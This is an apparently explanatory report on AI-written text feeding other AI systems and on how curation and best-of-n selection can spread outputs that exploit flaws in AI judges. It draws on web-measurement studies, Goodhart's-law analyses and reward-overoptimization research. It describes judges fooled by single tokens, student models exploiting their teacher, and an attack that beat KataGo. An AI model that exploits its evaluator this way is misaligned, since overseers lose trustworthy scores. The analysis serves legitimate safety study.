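# AI-generated content as input to other AI systems, and whether it creates pressure on their weak spots

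## What it means for one AI system's output to become another's input

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and continues it, a small piece at a time, using patterns learned in training on a very large body of earlier writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and automatic summarizers run on such models. At first, people wrote nearly all of their input. Now a growing share comes from other language models, including web pages, search results, stored notes, job applications and messages between programs. The question is whether text that circulates this way can come to exploit faults in the systems that take it in, even when no human intends an attack.

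Developers seldom offer the public a model by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model (GPT-5, for example) from the system around it (ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access). One common addition is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, so the answer can draw on a page published that morning. Another addition turns the model into an agent, which takes actions over many steps. It runs a search or edits a file, then uses the result as input for its next step.

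Some models are used mainly as judges, to score, compare or approve work, often another model's. Developers use AI judges in training because fixed rules are crude. A rule that accepts only "0.5" will reject "1/2", and no simple rule can grade an essay.

In this report, the *reader* of a text is whichever system takes it in and acts on it. The same model can write in one exchange and be the reader in the next.

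### Four routes

Training data is the slowest route. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and train the model on billions or trillions of examples. These include any AI-written text that is on the web by then and passes the filters. Developers also add AI-written text deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift toward synthetic data, artificial examples that imitate real ones, which saves human labour in the later stages of training. Training on AI-written text changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, so it can affect every later conversation.

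A retrieved page does not change the model's weights. It affects one answer and is then gone from the input, but it stays online, available to other readers and for later questions.

An agent on a long job cannot keep everything in its input, so it writes notes and reads them again later. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation histories, memory buffers, reflections and summaries among the material that agents reuse. Some designs pool the notes of many users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), a study of such pooling, describes agents that applied one user's choice of a hot drink, or preference for business-class flights, when acting for someone else. This happened even though the prompts labelled each preference with its owner and put the current user's wishes first.

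Agents can also become connected without anyone planning it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 deployments of agents in public code repositories and found that only the tools and infrastructure can keep agents apart, not separate task labels. In one family of web-browsing environments, agents on different tasks used the same application accounts, which is a possible channel between them. A retail test environment built fresh data for every trial and had no such channel. Where a channel exists, faults can spread quickly because each agent trusts the shared memory, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out.

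The last route is work submitted for scoring. During training, a model sends answers to a judge model, and training adjusts the model toward answers that score well. Outside training, an applicant's chatbot drafts a cover letter and an employer's screening model ranks it.

The routes differ considerably in how fast the reader's response reaches the writer. When a model is trained against an AI judge, the response comes back immediately and automatically. A publisher whose pages rank low in an AI-run search may take months to notice and imitate the pages ranked above them. The writer of a web page that ends up in training data may never get a response.

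### Weak spots

A weak spot is a kind of input that causes an AI system to make errors its makers did not want, whether or not anyone has found it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a very simple example in models that mark answers to reasoning problems right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. These judges can mark an answer correct when it consists only of a symbol or a phrase that usually opens a worked solution. Using more computation during judging did not remove the fault, but training on suitably altered examples greatly reduced it.

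An AI judge that gives credit for a lone punctuation mark could grade honest answers for years without harming anyone, because students who want their homework marked don't submit answers like that.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point with an extreme example. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, which is one in 10²³⁰⁰. If a billion inputs a second had arrived since the Big Bang, chosen without regard to which ones are bad, the chance that any of them was bad would be about one in 10²²⁷³, but someone who understands the program and searches for a bad input may find one in an afternoon.

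Weak spots are much less rare in language models, but machine learning has the same gap between testing and searching. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on image classifiers, recounts an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random samples. Yet its learned boundary was wrong along most of its axes, passing inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so each sphere had to contain points the network would misclassify, all of which the random samples had missed.

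Consider a hypothetical case in which one answer in a million triggers a judge's fault. A judge that grades a thousand answers a day will grade such an answer about once every three years. A training run that produces ten million answers will include about ten, and each one will nudge the writing model toward producing more of them.

### Pressure without an attacker

Optimization pressure is any process that makes inputs that score well with a reader more common over time. An adversary, meaning a person or system that deliberately looks for inputs that make a reader fail, can supply this pressure, but so can a process with no intentions. In the MIRI dialogue, a character suggests, roughly, that the danger begins when somebody hostile turns up, and the security expert replies that this is almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

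An older idea about measurement supports the same conclusion. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this happens. The measure may match the goal only imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Selecting hard for the measure may lead to extreme cases where the old correlation no longer holds. The measure may correlate with the goal without causing it. The fourth way, in which somebody games the measure, is the only one that requires an adversary.

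*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies this to AI judges. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may learn to reward length, and training against that judge then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats active manipulation of the judge as a separate category. It describes such manipulation as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, but warns that this would probably change. If no manipulation occurred, the failures the paper measured came from pressure alone.

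The absence of an attacker does not prove that there is optimization pressure. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) studies personal assistants that keep notes on their users, and it assumes no attacker. The assistant records ordinary conversation, and the notes later act as unsafe defaults. This could happen through error alone, without any process that favours the bad notes over the good ones.

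### How much it matters

Researchers disagree about whether weak spots deserve much attention where nobody is searching for them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should not pay for a model that resists adversarial inputs. They use a simple cost model in which A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, p is the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that a resistant version gives up. If every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, none succeeds against the resistant one, and all errors cost the same, then the ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the resistant model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the resistant model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. Training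 it can also take 100 to 1,000 times the computation. Raff and colleagues allow for exceptions, chiefly where an adversarial error costs far more than an ordinary one, as with a fraudulent loan whose proceeds have left the country.

Nearly everything here depends on p, the share of inputs that trigger the weak spot, and p can rise without any attacker. The model ties p to the number of attackers, so a judge inside a training run, which is internal and never deals with customers, would be an unlikely target. But the answers it scores come from a process that moves steadily toward high scores, and if that process reaches the judge's weak spot, more of the inputs will trigger it. The formula doesn't depend on intent, so at a share of 20% it would still justify giving up 19 points of accuracy.

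*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, takes a similar position. It considers a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which developers use to train or check the main one. It notes that the "adversary" that exploits a helper may be a fairly stupid process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard routine that improves a model's score by adjusting its weights in small steps. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) repeats the point, saying that in most circumstances we should expect a "student" model to exploit the "teacher" model that trains it.

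In the 2023 essay, the risk depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability depends on computation and information. The main system may have only a rough idea of how the helper evaluates work, or it may be able to query the helper freely, or even have its weights and source code. Incentive comes from the training setup and implies no motive. It is high when the helper's score is the training target, because an answer that fools the helper gets the same score as a good one. It is low when the main system learns by imitating human demonstrations, because the only pressure is to match the examples.

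A tool that only inspects a model gives it no training signal. But if the developers abort a run whenever the tool finds a problem, change some settings and try again, the version they keep is one that passed. This selection creates some unintended pressure against the tool, much as trying many variants leads researchers to overfit to a test set.

A mindless search can find weak spots in a very strong system when it is rewarded for doing so. FAR.AI's researchers demonstrated this with a deliberate attack on KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. They trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The researchers chose the goal, but the training process found how to achieve it. This result doesn't establish how often rewards accidentally favor exploiting weak spots.

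Both sides could accept that most users of a chatbot never encounter its worst faults, since nothing steers them there. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that a function can be right almost all the time on natural inputs and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search. The two sides mainly disagree about how many of the everyday arrangements in which AI systems take in each other's text amount to a search, which is an open empirical question.

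### More text, drift and selection

Errors among AI systems that read AI-written text can rise simply because there is more of it, so a rise would not show whether the text creates pressure on their weak spots. Suppose a summarizer errs on pages containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of human-written pages and 3% of AI-written ones. If AI-written pages grow from 10% to 60% of the total, the share of pages containing the phrase rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. That share stops rising once the mix of human and AI-written pages stops changing.

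Drift is change that builds up through chance and copying errors. One model rewrites a page, another rewrites that version, and after ten rounds some phrases have disappeared and others have become more common for reasons unrelated to the summarizer. Drift may make the troublesome phrase more common or eliminate it.

Selection occurs when people or programs keep, copy or reward some texts over others because of how a reader responds to them. If the summarizer's error makes a page look more relevant, and publishers copy the pages that do well, the phrase spreads because of the error. Selection is not always harmful, since a reader that mostly scores good work highly will mostly make good work more common. The harm comes from whatever part of its scoring does not track quality.

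One way to distinguish selection from drift or a simple change in the mix is to replace the summarizer with one that has different faults. If selection was at work, the old phrase should lose its advantage, and phrases that suit the new summarizer's faults should begin to spread. Otherwise, the old phrase should carry on much as before. An experimenter can make this swap in a laboratory, but it is much harder on the open web, where many readers respond to the same pages and all three processes can run at once.

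## How much of what AI systems read was written by AI

Outsiders can measure AI-written text on the public web fairly well, but they can't see an agent's private notes or the answers that a company's judge models score. Most of the web studies use data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives a large part of the public web. Developers train language models on filtered versions of this archive, so counting its AI-written pages gives a rough idea of how much AI text is in the raw data for future models.

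### Counting pages

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the nonprofit Pew Research Center of 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a freely available detector from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. The detector scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the researchers counted a page as showing significant signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages met that threshold. Among pages published after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%.

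The 35% is based on much less evidence, at most about 1,500 of the July pages, because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center warns that these dated pages are not a random subset of the web. If they were typical, the two percentages together would imply that about 29% of English pages are newer than ChatGPT, but Pew's data can't confirm that.

AI text is also spread unevenly. In the 2026 crawls, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are uncertain. The detector also flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages from before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps half of the .edu pages it flagged in 2026 are false alarms, and the .gov figure is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

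Three other groups studied different sets of pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, and judged each page by the longest paragraph in its earliest saved copy. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get found in search engines and chatbots, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages and tried to correct for the detectors' mistakes.

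| Study | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The dated pages among them that are newer than ChatGPT | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 49.9% (mainly AI-written) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | about 24% (English only: 32.8%) |

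### Why the answers differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the age of the pages counted. Nearly everything published before late 2022 is human-written, and a lot of it is still online, so the share of AI writing is lower across the whole web than among new pages.

Estimates also depend on the kind and length of the pages sampled. Graphite accepted only pages with a publication date, at least 100 words and markup that identifies them as articles. That excludes many product listings and company home pages, and it probably favours sites that want search engines to find them. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or helped write 30% of pages with at least 300 words, but only 15% of those with fewer than 150.

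Pew notes that its 35% is in line with the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but this is weaker support than it looks, because the two figures cover different periods and could easily agree by chance. Theirs is for pages that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's is an average over everything dated since November 2022, including pages from 2023, when AI text was much rarer, and pages from the first half of 2026.

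The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found on English pages is harder to explain, since both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl in the same summer. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text and removed menus and other clutter before running the detector. They estimate that without those steps it would flag 13 to 19% of English pages. That would close most of the gap, although the whole range is above Pew's 10% and doesn't bracket it as they say. The two teams also seem to have run the detector differently, because it flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT and 4.5% of Visokay and colleagues' English pages from before 2022.

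Their 24% estimate has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but this understates the uncertainty. When they ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, it flagged only 8 to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. They also assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In a pilot that let accuracy change gradually, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%.

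The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the share of new pages stays flat, the share of all pages can still rise as new pages join or replace old ones, but the rise should gradually slow. The acceleration suggests either that AI text is spreading among the kinds of page Graphite leaves out or that the archive is filling with new pages faster than before.

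How much AI-generated text an AI system reads depends on which sites its data comes from. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a score based on how many well-linked sites link to them. Pages written or edited by AI made up 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked 90% of sites, which include many small-business and personal sites, and 11.6% of pages on the few hundred highest-ranked sites. A developer who samples all pages equally will therefore collect more AI text than one who favours well-linked sites.

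### Who is doing the reading

Automated programs, or bots, now request more web pages than people do. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites and sells tools for controlling bots, put their share of page requests at 57.6% in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web’s top user?*. That count includes search-engine indexers and many other simple programs, so it doesn't show that AI systems read most of the web. AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests in Cloudflare's 2025 figures, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*.

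Agents account for little of this traffic so far, though their share is growing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms rose 7,851% in one year. That is roughly an 80-fold increase, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research, says that agents still made up a tiny percentage of the total. Programs that gather training data accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. HUMAN Security sees only its own customers' sites, and over 95% of the AI traffic it recorded involved shopping, media or travel.

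Traffic figures don't show who wrote the pages, but *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) provides a more direct measure for AI search tools. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through Pangram's detector, which classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. This is below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages in general, but it doesn't prove that the tools avoid AI text, because questions about health or politics often lead to official sites and news outlets, which may use less of it.

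Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, may favor AI-generated documents. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that the summaries cite these documents more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for search rank. One co-author founded a company that sells AI detection.

Nearly all these estimates of AI text depend on detectors, and most depend on Pangram's. Studies that share a detector also share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate methods would be. A smaller concern is that Pangram gave research credits to Visokay and colleagues and a grant to Dolezal and colleagues. Both teams say the company had no influence on their work.

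### Telling AI text from human text

Some detectors, including Pangram's, learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others, including Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to produce more predictable words than people do.

Commercial detectors now do very well on ordinary AI writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Two made no mistakes on 495 human passages, and the third wrongly flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a short, plain prompt. When models imitated an author's style from five samples, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. Pangram, one of the detectors, missed 48% of the scientific passages that Gemini wrote this way, though there were only 33 of them.

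A count of AI-written pages can be corrected if the detector's error rates are known. Let p be the true share of AI-written pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(s − f). If the detector behind Pew's 10% caught 70% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, the true share would be 9/69, or about 13%.

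The same numbers can be used to estimate how much AI text a developer could filter out. In benchmark tests, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, after Visokay and colleagues excluded material that overlapped with its training data. If a developer used it to filter a collection of English pages that was 32.8% AI-written, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the human pages, removing everything flagged would cut the AI share to about 12%. The filter would discard a far larger share of human-written pages that mix English with another language, since it flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022. In other languages, it caught only 36% of AI text.

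Pangram's newest commercial model is much more accurate, flagging only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but Pangram charges for it by the word. At the speed Visokay and colleagues recorded, about 30 texts a second, one copy of the free model would need roughly 20 months to process the 1.6 billion usable pages in an average crawl.

A filter like this would also select for AI text that fools a reader, because the only AI text left would be what the detector mistook for human writing. This would happen even if no one intended to deceive the detector.

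A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model hides in its choice of words, which a matching program can test for later. A developer could use the test to filter out text from any company that adds a watermark and shares the test, but would miss text from models without one and text reworded enough to erase the pattern. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easy to circumvent. They report that numerous countries have passed mandates that rely on watermarks or after-the-fact detection, and cite the European Union's AI Act as an example. They think such rules may prove inadequate.

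They would rely more on origin labels, which are cryptographically signed records of where a piece of content came from. The C2PA standard already defines such labels. If human authors used them widely, a developer could keep only pages with a verified human origin. But a missing label wouldn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the page, and the developer would have to throw away most older human writing, which has no label.

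None of these methods tests whether a text triggers a model's weak spots. A developer who removed every AI-written page would lose a lot of harmless text and keep any human-written pages that trigger those weak spots.

### Exposure without pressure

As AI text spreads, readers encounter more of its typical traits. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors.

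In Pew's count of pages published since ChatGPT's launch, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. A screening model with a fault triggered by em dashes would now encounter them about twice as often, but the count gives no evidence that search engines or AI judges rewarded pages for having them.

Graphite's plateau comes closer to evidence of selection. The agency suspects that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because publishers learned that such articles do badly in search, which a separate Graphite study supports. If so, search engines are one kind of reader whose response is already limiting how much AI text people publish. But Graphite did not ask publishers for their reasons, and the share would also level off if the market had run out of new adopters. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following individual publishers to see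 whether the ones whose AI articles ranked badly were the ones who cut back.

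## How selection can find weak spots that nobody is looking for

If publishers stopped posting AI articles because search engines ranked them badly, each engine's rankings would affect which pages it had to index a year later, even though nobody at the publishers or the search companies was studying the engine's faults. The same process can make pages that exploit a weak spot more common, provided four conditions hold.

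Selection requires the texts to vary, since a reader that receives a thousand identical pages cannot favor one over another. The reader's response must also affect which texts survive, as when a publisher keeps updating the pages that rank well and deletes the rest. Something must then copy the survivors. A rival publisher may imitate them, a developer may train the next model on them, or an agent may carry them over into its notes. Finally, the copying must happen faster than new text from elsewhere dilutes the copies and faster than people notice and correct the fault.

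Copying produces only drift if the reader's response doesn't affect what survives. If nobody copies the survivors, a bad page that ranks first remains a single bad page. None of the conditions requires anyone to want the outcome. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) studies how measures fail when people select on them, and counts evolution as an important form of such selection because each generation grows out of what the previous one kept.

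### A model of repeated curation

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modeled this process mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They started from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four images for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, includes only the enlarged ones, so a model trained on it learns from images that somebody preferred.

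Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model in round t produces the output x. In each round the model produces K outputs independently, and the reader keeps one of them, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's score. If K = 2 and one output scores 2 points more than the other, it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be kept, so the reader keeps it 88% of the time. The next model then trains on the kept outputs and, by assumption, learns their frequencies perfectly.

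To find how common x becomes, count the ways it can be the output that the reader keeps. It can occupy any of K places, it turns up in a given place with probability pₜ(x), and its chance of winning from there depends on its K − 1 rivals, which come from the same model. Writing S for the sum of e^r over those rivals gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) = E[K·e^r / (e^r + S)].

E is the average over all the rivals x might meet. An output with H above 1 becomes more common. If every output scores the same, H is 1 for all of them and nothing changes. H is always below K, because even an output that won every contest it entered would become only K times as common.

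When K is large, S is close to K times the average of e^r, and K cancels out:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r / E[e^r].

The model in this loop never receives a score and only learns to imitate the outputs that were kept. Ferbach and colleagues had human users in mind, but the algebra is the same if an AI judge or a ranking model picks the outputs. In that case, r includes that system's errors.

Averaging e^r over the new distribution shows how fast the scores rise. For large K, the average rises in each round by exactly the variance of e^r divided by its current average. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the value of e^r at the highest score available. Selection therefore works fastest when outputs differ widely in score. Removing low-scoring outputs reduces these differences, and the variance eventually falls to zero.

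Repeating the large-K step t times multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(t·r), up to a constant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, leads to the same formula. It maximizes the model's average score minus a penalty, β times the distance from the starting model, and the best solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. The two results match when β = 1/t, so five rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.2, and every further round corresponds to a weaker penalty. A developer who runs preference training chooses β and can decide to stop, but nobody chooses the number of rounds on the open web.

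### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated from the formulas above. Ordinary outputs score 0. Initially, one output in 10,000 contains a pattern that triggers a flaw in the reader and adds 2 points to the score without making the output better. The table shows the share of all outputs that contain the pattern when every round consists of curated text, and when half of each round is fresh text that contains the pattern at the original rate.

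| Round | All curated, large K | All curated, K = 2 | Half fresh, large K | Half fresh, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 69% | 0.17% | 6.8% | 0.03% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.8% | 42% | 0.03% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 55% | 42% | 0.04% |

With large K and no fresh text, each round multiplies the odds of meeting the pattern by e². The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and reach e¹⁰ to 9,999, or about 2.2 to 1, after five rounds. With K = 2, an output containing the pattern is at first nearly always paired with one that lacks it and wins 88% of those pairings, so the pattern's share grows by a factor of 1.76 per round. Growth slows once both outputs in a pair often contain the pattern, and the share passes half in round 16.

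With large K, the pattern makes up about 4% of outputs after three rounds, and the average score has risen from almost 0 to 0.08. Two rounds later the average is 1.38. Someone tracking only the average would have had little warning and might well have mistaken the jump for an improvement in quality.

### The growth factor

Whether the pattern takes off depends on one number. Let s be the share of each round's text that has come through curation, and q the pattern's rate in the fresh text that makes up the rest. The pattern's share p then follows

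pₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)q + s·H·pₜ.

While the pattern is rare, nearly everything it competes with is ordinary, and a score advantage of d points gives H = K·e^d / (e^d + K − 1). Curation and copying multiply the pattern's share by the growth factor, g = s·H, in each round. If g is above 1, the pattern spreads until it competes mainly with other copies of itself. If g is below 1, the pattern fades to a low level, (1 − s)q/(1 − g), which the fresh text maintains.

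In the half-fresh columns of the table, g is 3.7 for large K and 0.88 for K = 2. With K = 2, the pattern settles at about 4 in 10,000, only four times its natural rate. With large K, it spreads until H falls to 2, at a share of 42%.

Because H is always less than K, a pattern cannot spread at all if s is below 1/K, however severe the flaw. Ferbach and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in this notation, no output can become more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as common as it is in the fresh text. If users pick from four images and curated images make up 20% of each round, the limit is 4. This protection disappears when many texts compete for each place, as they may in a web search. For large K, the only remaining condition for spreading is that e^d must exceed 1/s, and a flaw worth 2 points meets it unless more than 86% of each round is fresh.

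Text counts toward s only if it stayed up or was copied because of how the reader responded to it. None of the web surveys measures this. The share of AI-written pages on the web is not a good estimate of s, because most of those pages may never have gone through any selection.

The same formula can account for correction. A filter that removes a fraction c of the texts containing the pattern multiplies the growth factor by about 1 − c. To keep the pattern from growing in the large-K example, the filter would have to remove 86% of these texts if all the text is curated, but only 73% if half is fresh. Filtering and adding fresh text can therefore work together even when neither would be enough alone.

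Once the reader is repaired so that the flaw earns no points, H is 1 and the pattern stops spreading, but existing copies remain. In a closed loop, a pattern that had reached 69% would stay at 69%. If half the content in each round were fresh, the pattern's share would halve every round, falling from 42% to about 1.3% in five rounds.

### Keeping only the best

Many systems use best-of-n sampling, which means they draw n answers from a model, score them all and return the one with the highest score. This selects far more strongly than a noisy choice between a few outputs, and it needs no retraining. If the pattern from the worked example earns the top score, the system returns it whenever it appears in at least one of the n answers. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for n = 100, 10% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 10,000.

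Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n, the standard figure is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The derivation replaces each answer with its percentile u in the original ranking. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this new density, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and substituting E[log u] = −1/n gives the formula. The KL is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

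The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also showed that the best of n answers beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4.

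A small KL provides little reassurance about a rare weak spot, because KL is an average. Raising a pattern from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 10 gives a KL of only 0.60, which is within the limit for best-of-4. Best-of-4 can't raise it that much, since it makes no answer more than four times as common, but the KL limit alone doesn't rule it out. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the best-of-n limit to a family of distance measures. The most extreme of these depends only on the largest factor by which any output's probability rose, and its limit is log n, which means that no answer becomes more than n times as common. This guarantee is more useful for weak spots than the limit on KL.

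### When a high score stops meaning quality

The mathematics so far makes no distinction between a flaw and a merit, because both raise the score. The four forms of Goodhart's law described earlier, which Manheim and Garrabrant named and formalized, help identify when a high score does not mean high quality.

In the regressional type, the score is quality plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable because it happens with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because the answer with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one.

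The effect of selection stops being mild when large errors are more common than large differences in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses scores that are the sum of quality and error. The link between score and quality only weakens when errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, the highest-scoring outputs tend to be worse than those just below them. Weak spots can produce such errors, which are absent from nearly all texts and very large in a few.

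For the extremal type, where the old correlation fails in extreme cases, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a model with three possible answers. A good answer (quality 0.9, score 0.62) and a mediocre one (quality 0.6, score 0.48) each come up 49% of the time. The remaining 2% is a "hack" with quality 0.4, which scores 0.64 because it has a feature that the scorer wrongly rewards. The scorer ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would probably pass a quick test. Calculating best-of-n from these numbers gives the following results.

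| Answers drawn (n) | Share of hacks | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Light selection helps, mostly by filtering out the mediocre answer. The benefit is gone by n = 19, and beyond that selection does more harm than good, even though the score keeps rising.

Only the regressional and extremal types can arise from selection alone, and they are enough to expose a weak spot. The causal type requires somebody to change the text, as when a publisher imitates the surface features of successful pages, and the adversarial type requires an adversary.

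A flawed score doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's score gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers perfectly. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the kind of answer that selection is pushing toward. The paper also cites an experiment by Wahi in which one mutated prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, without improving precision in finding defects.

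Experiments with real scorers often produce the rise and fall in the table. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a fixed model stood in for human raters, and true quality at first rose with the square root of the KL, then declined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far selection can safely go given the amount of data behind the scorer. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard and trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. The achievable gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller.

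They advise letting the KL grow only as fast as that logarithm. More data then helps very little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. People who run such a system can keep to this kind of KL limit, but a loop that no one manages has no such limit, so optimization can continue past the peak.

### Several readers, and readers that change

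Ferbach's theory assumes one reader with fixed tastes. Real texts have many readers, whose different faults might cancel out. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which one of two scorers, chosen at random each time, picks the outputs. When the scorers favour clearly different outputs, the loop settles on a mixture of both kinds, in proportion to how often each scorer picks.

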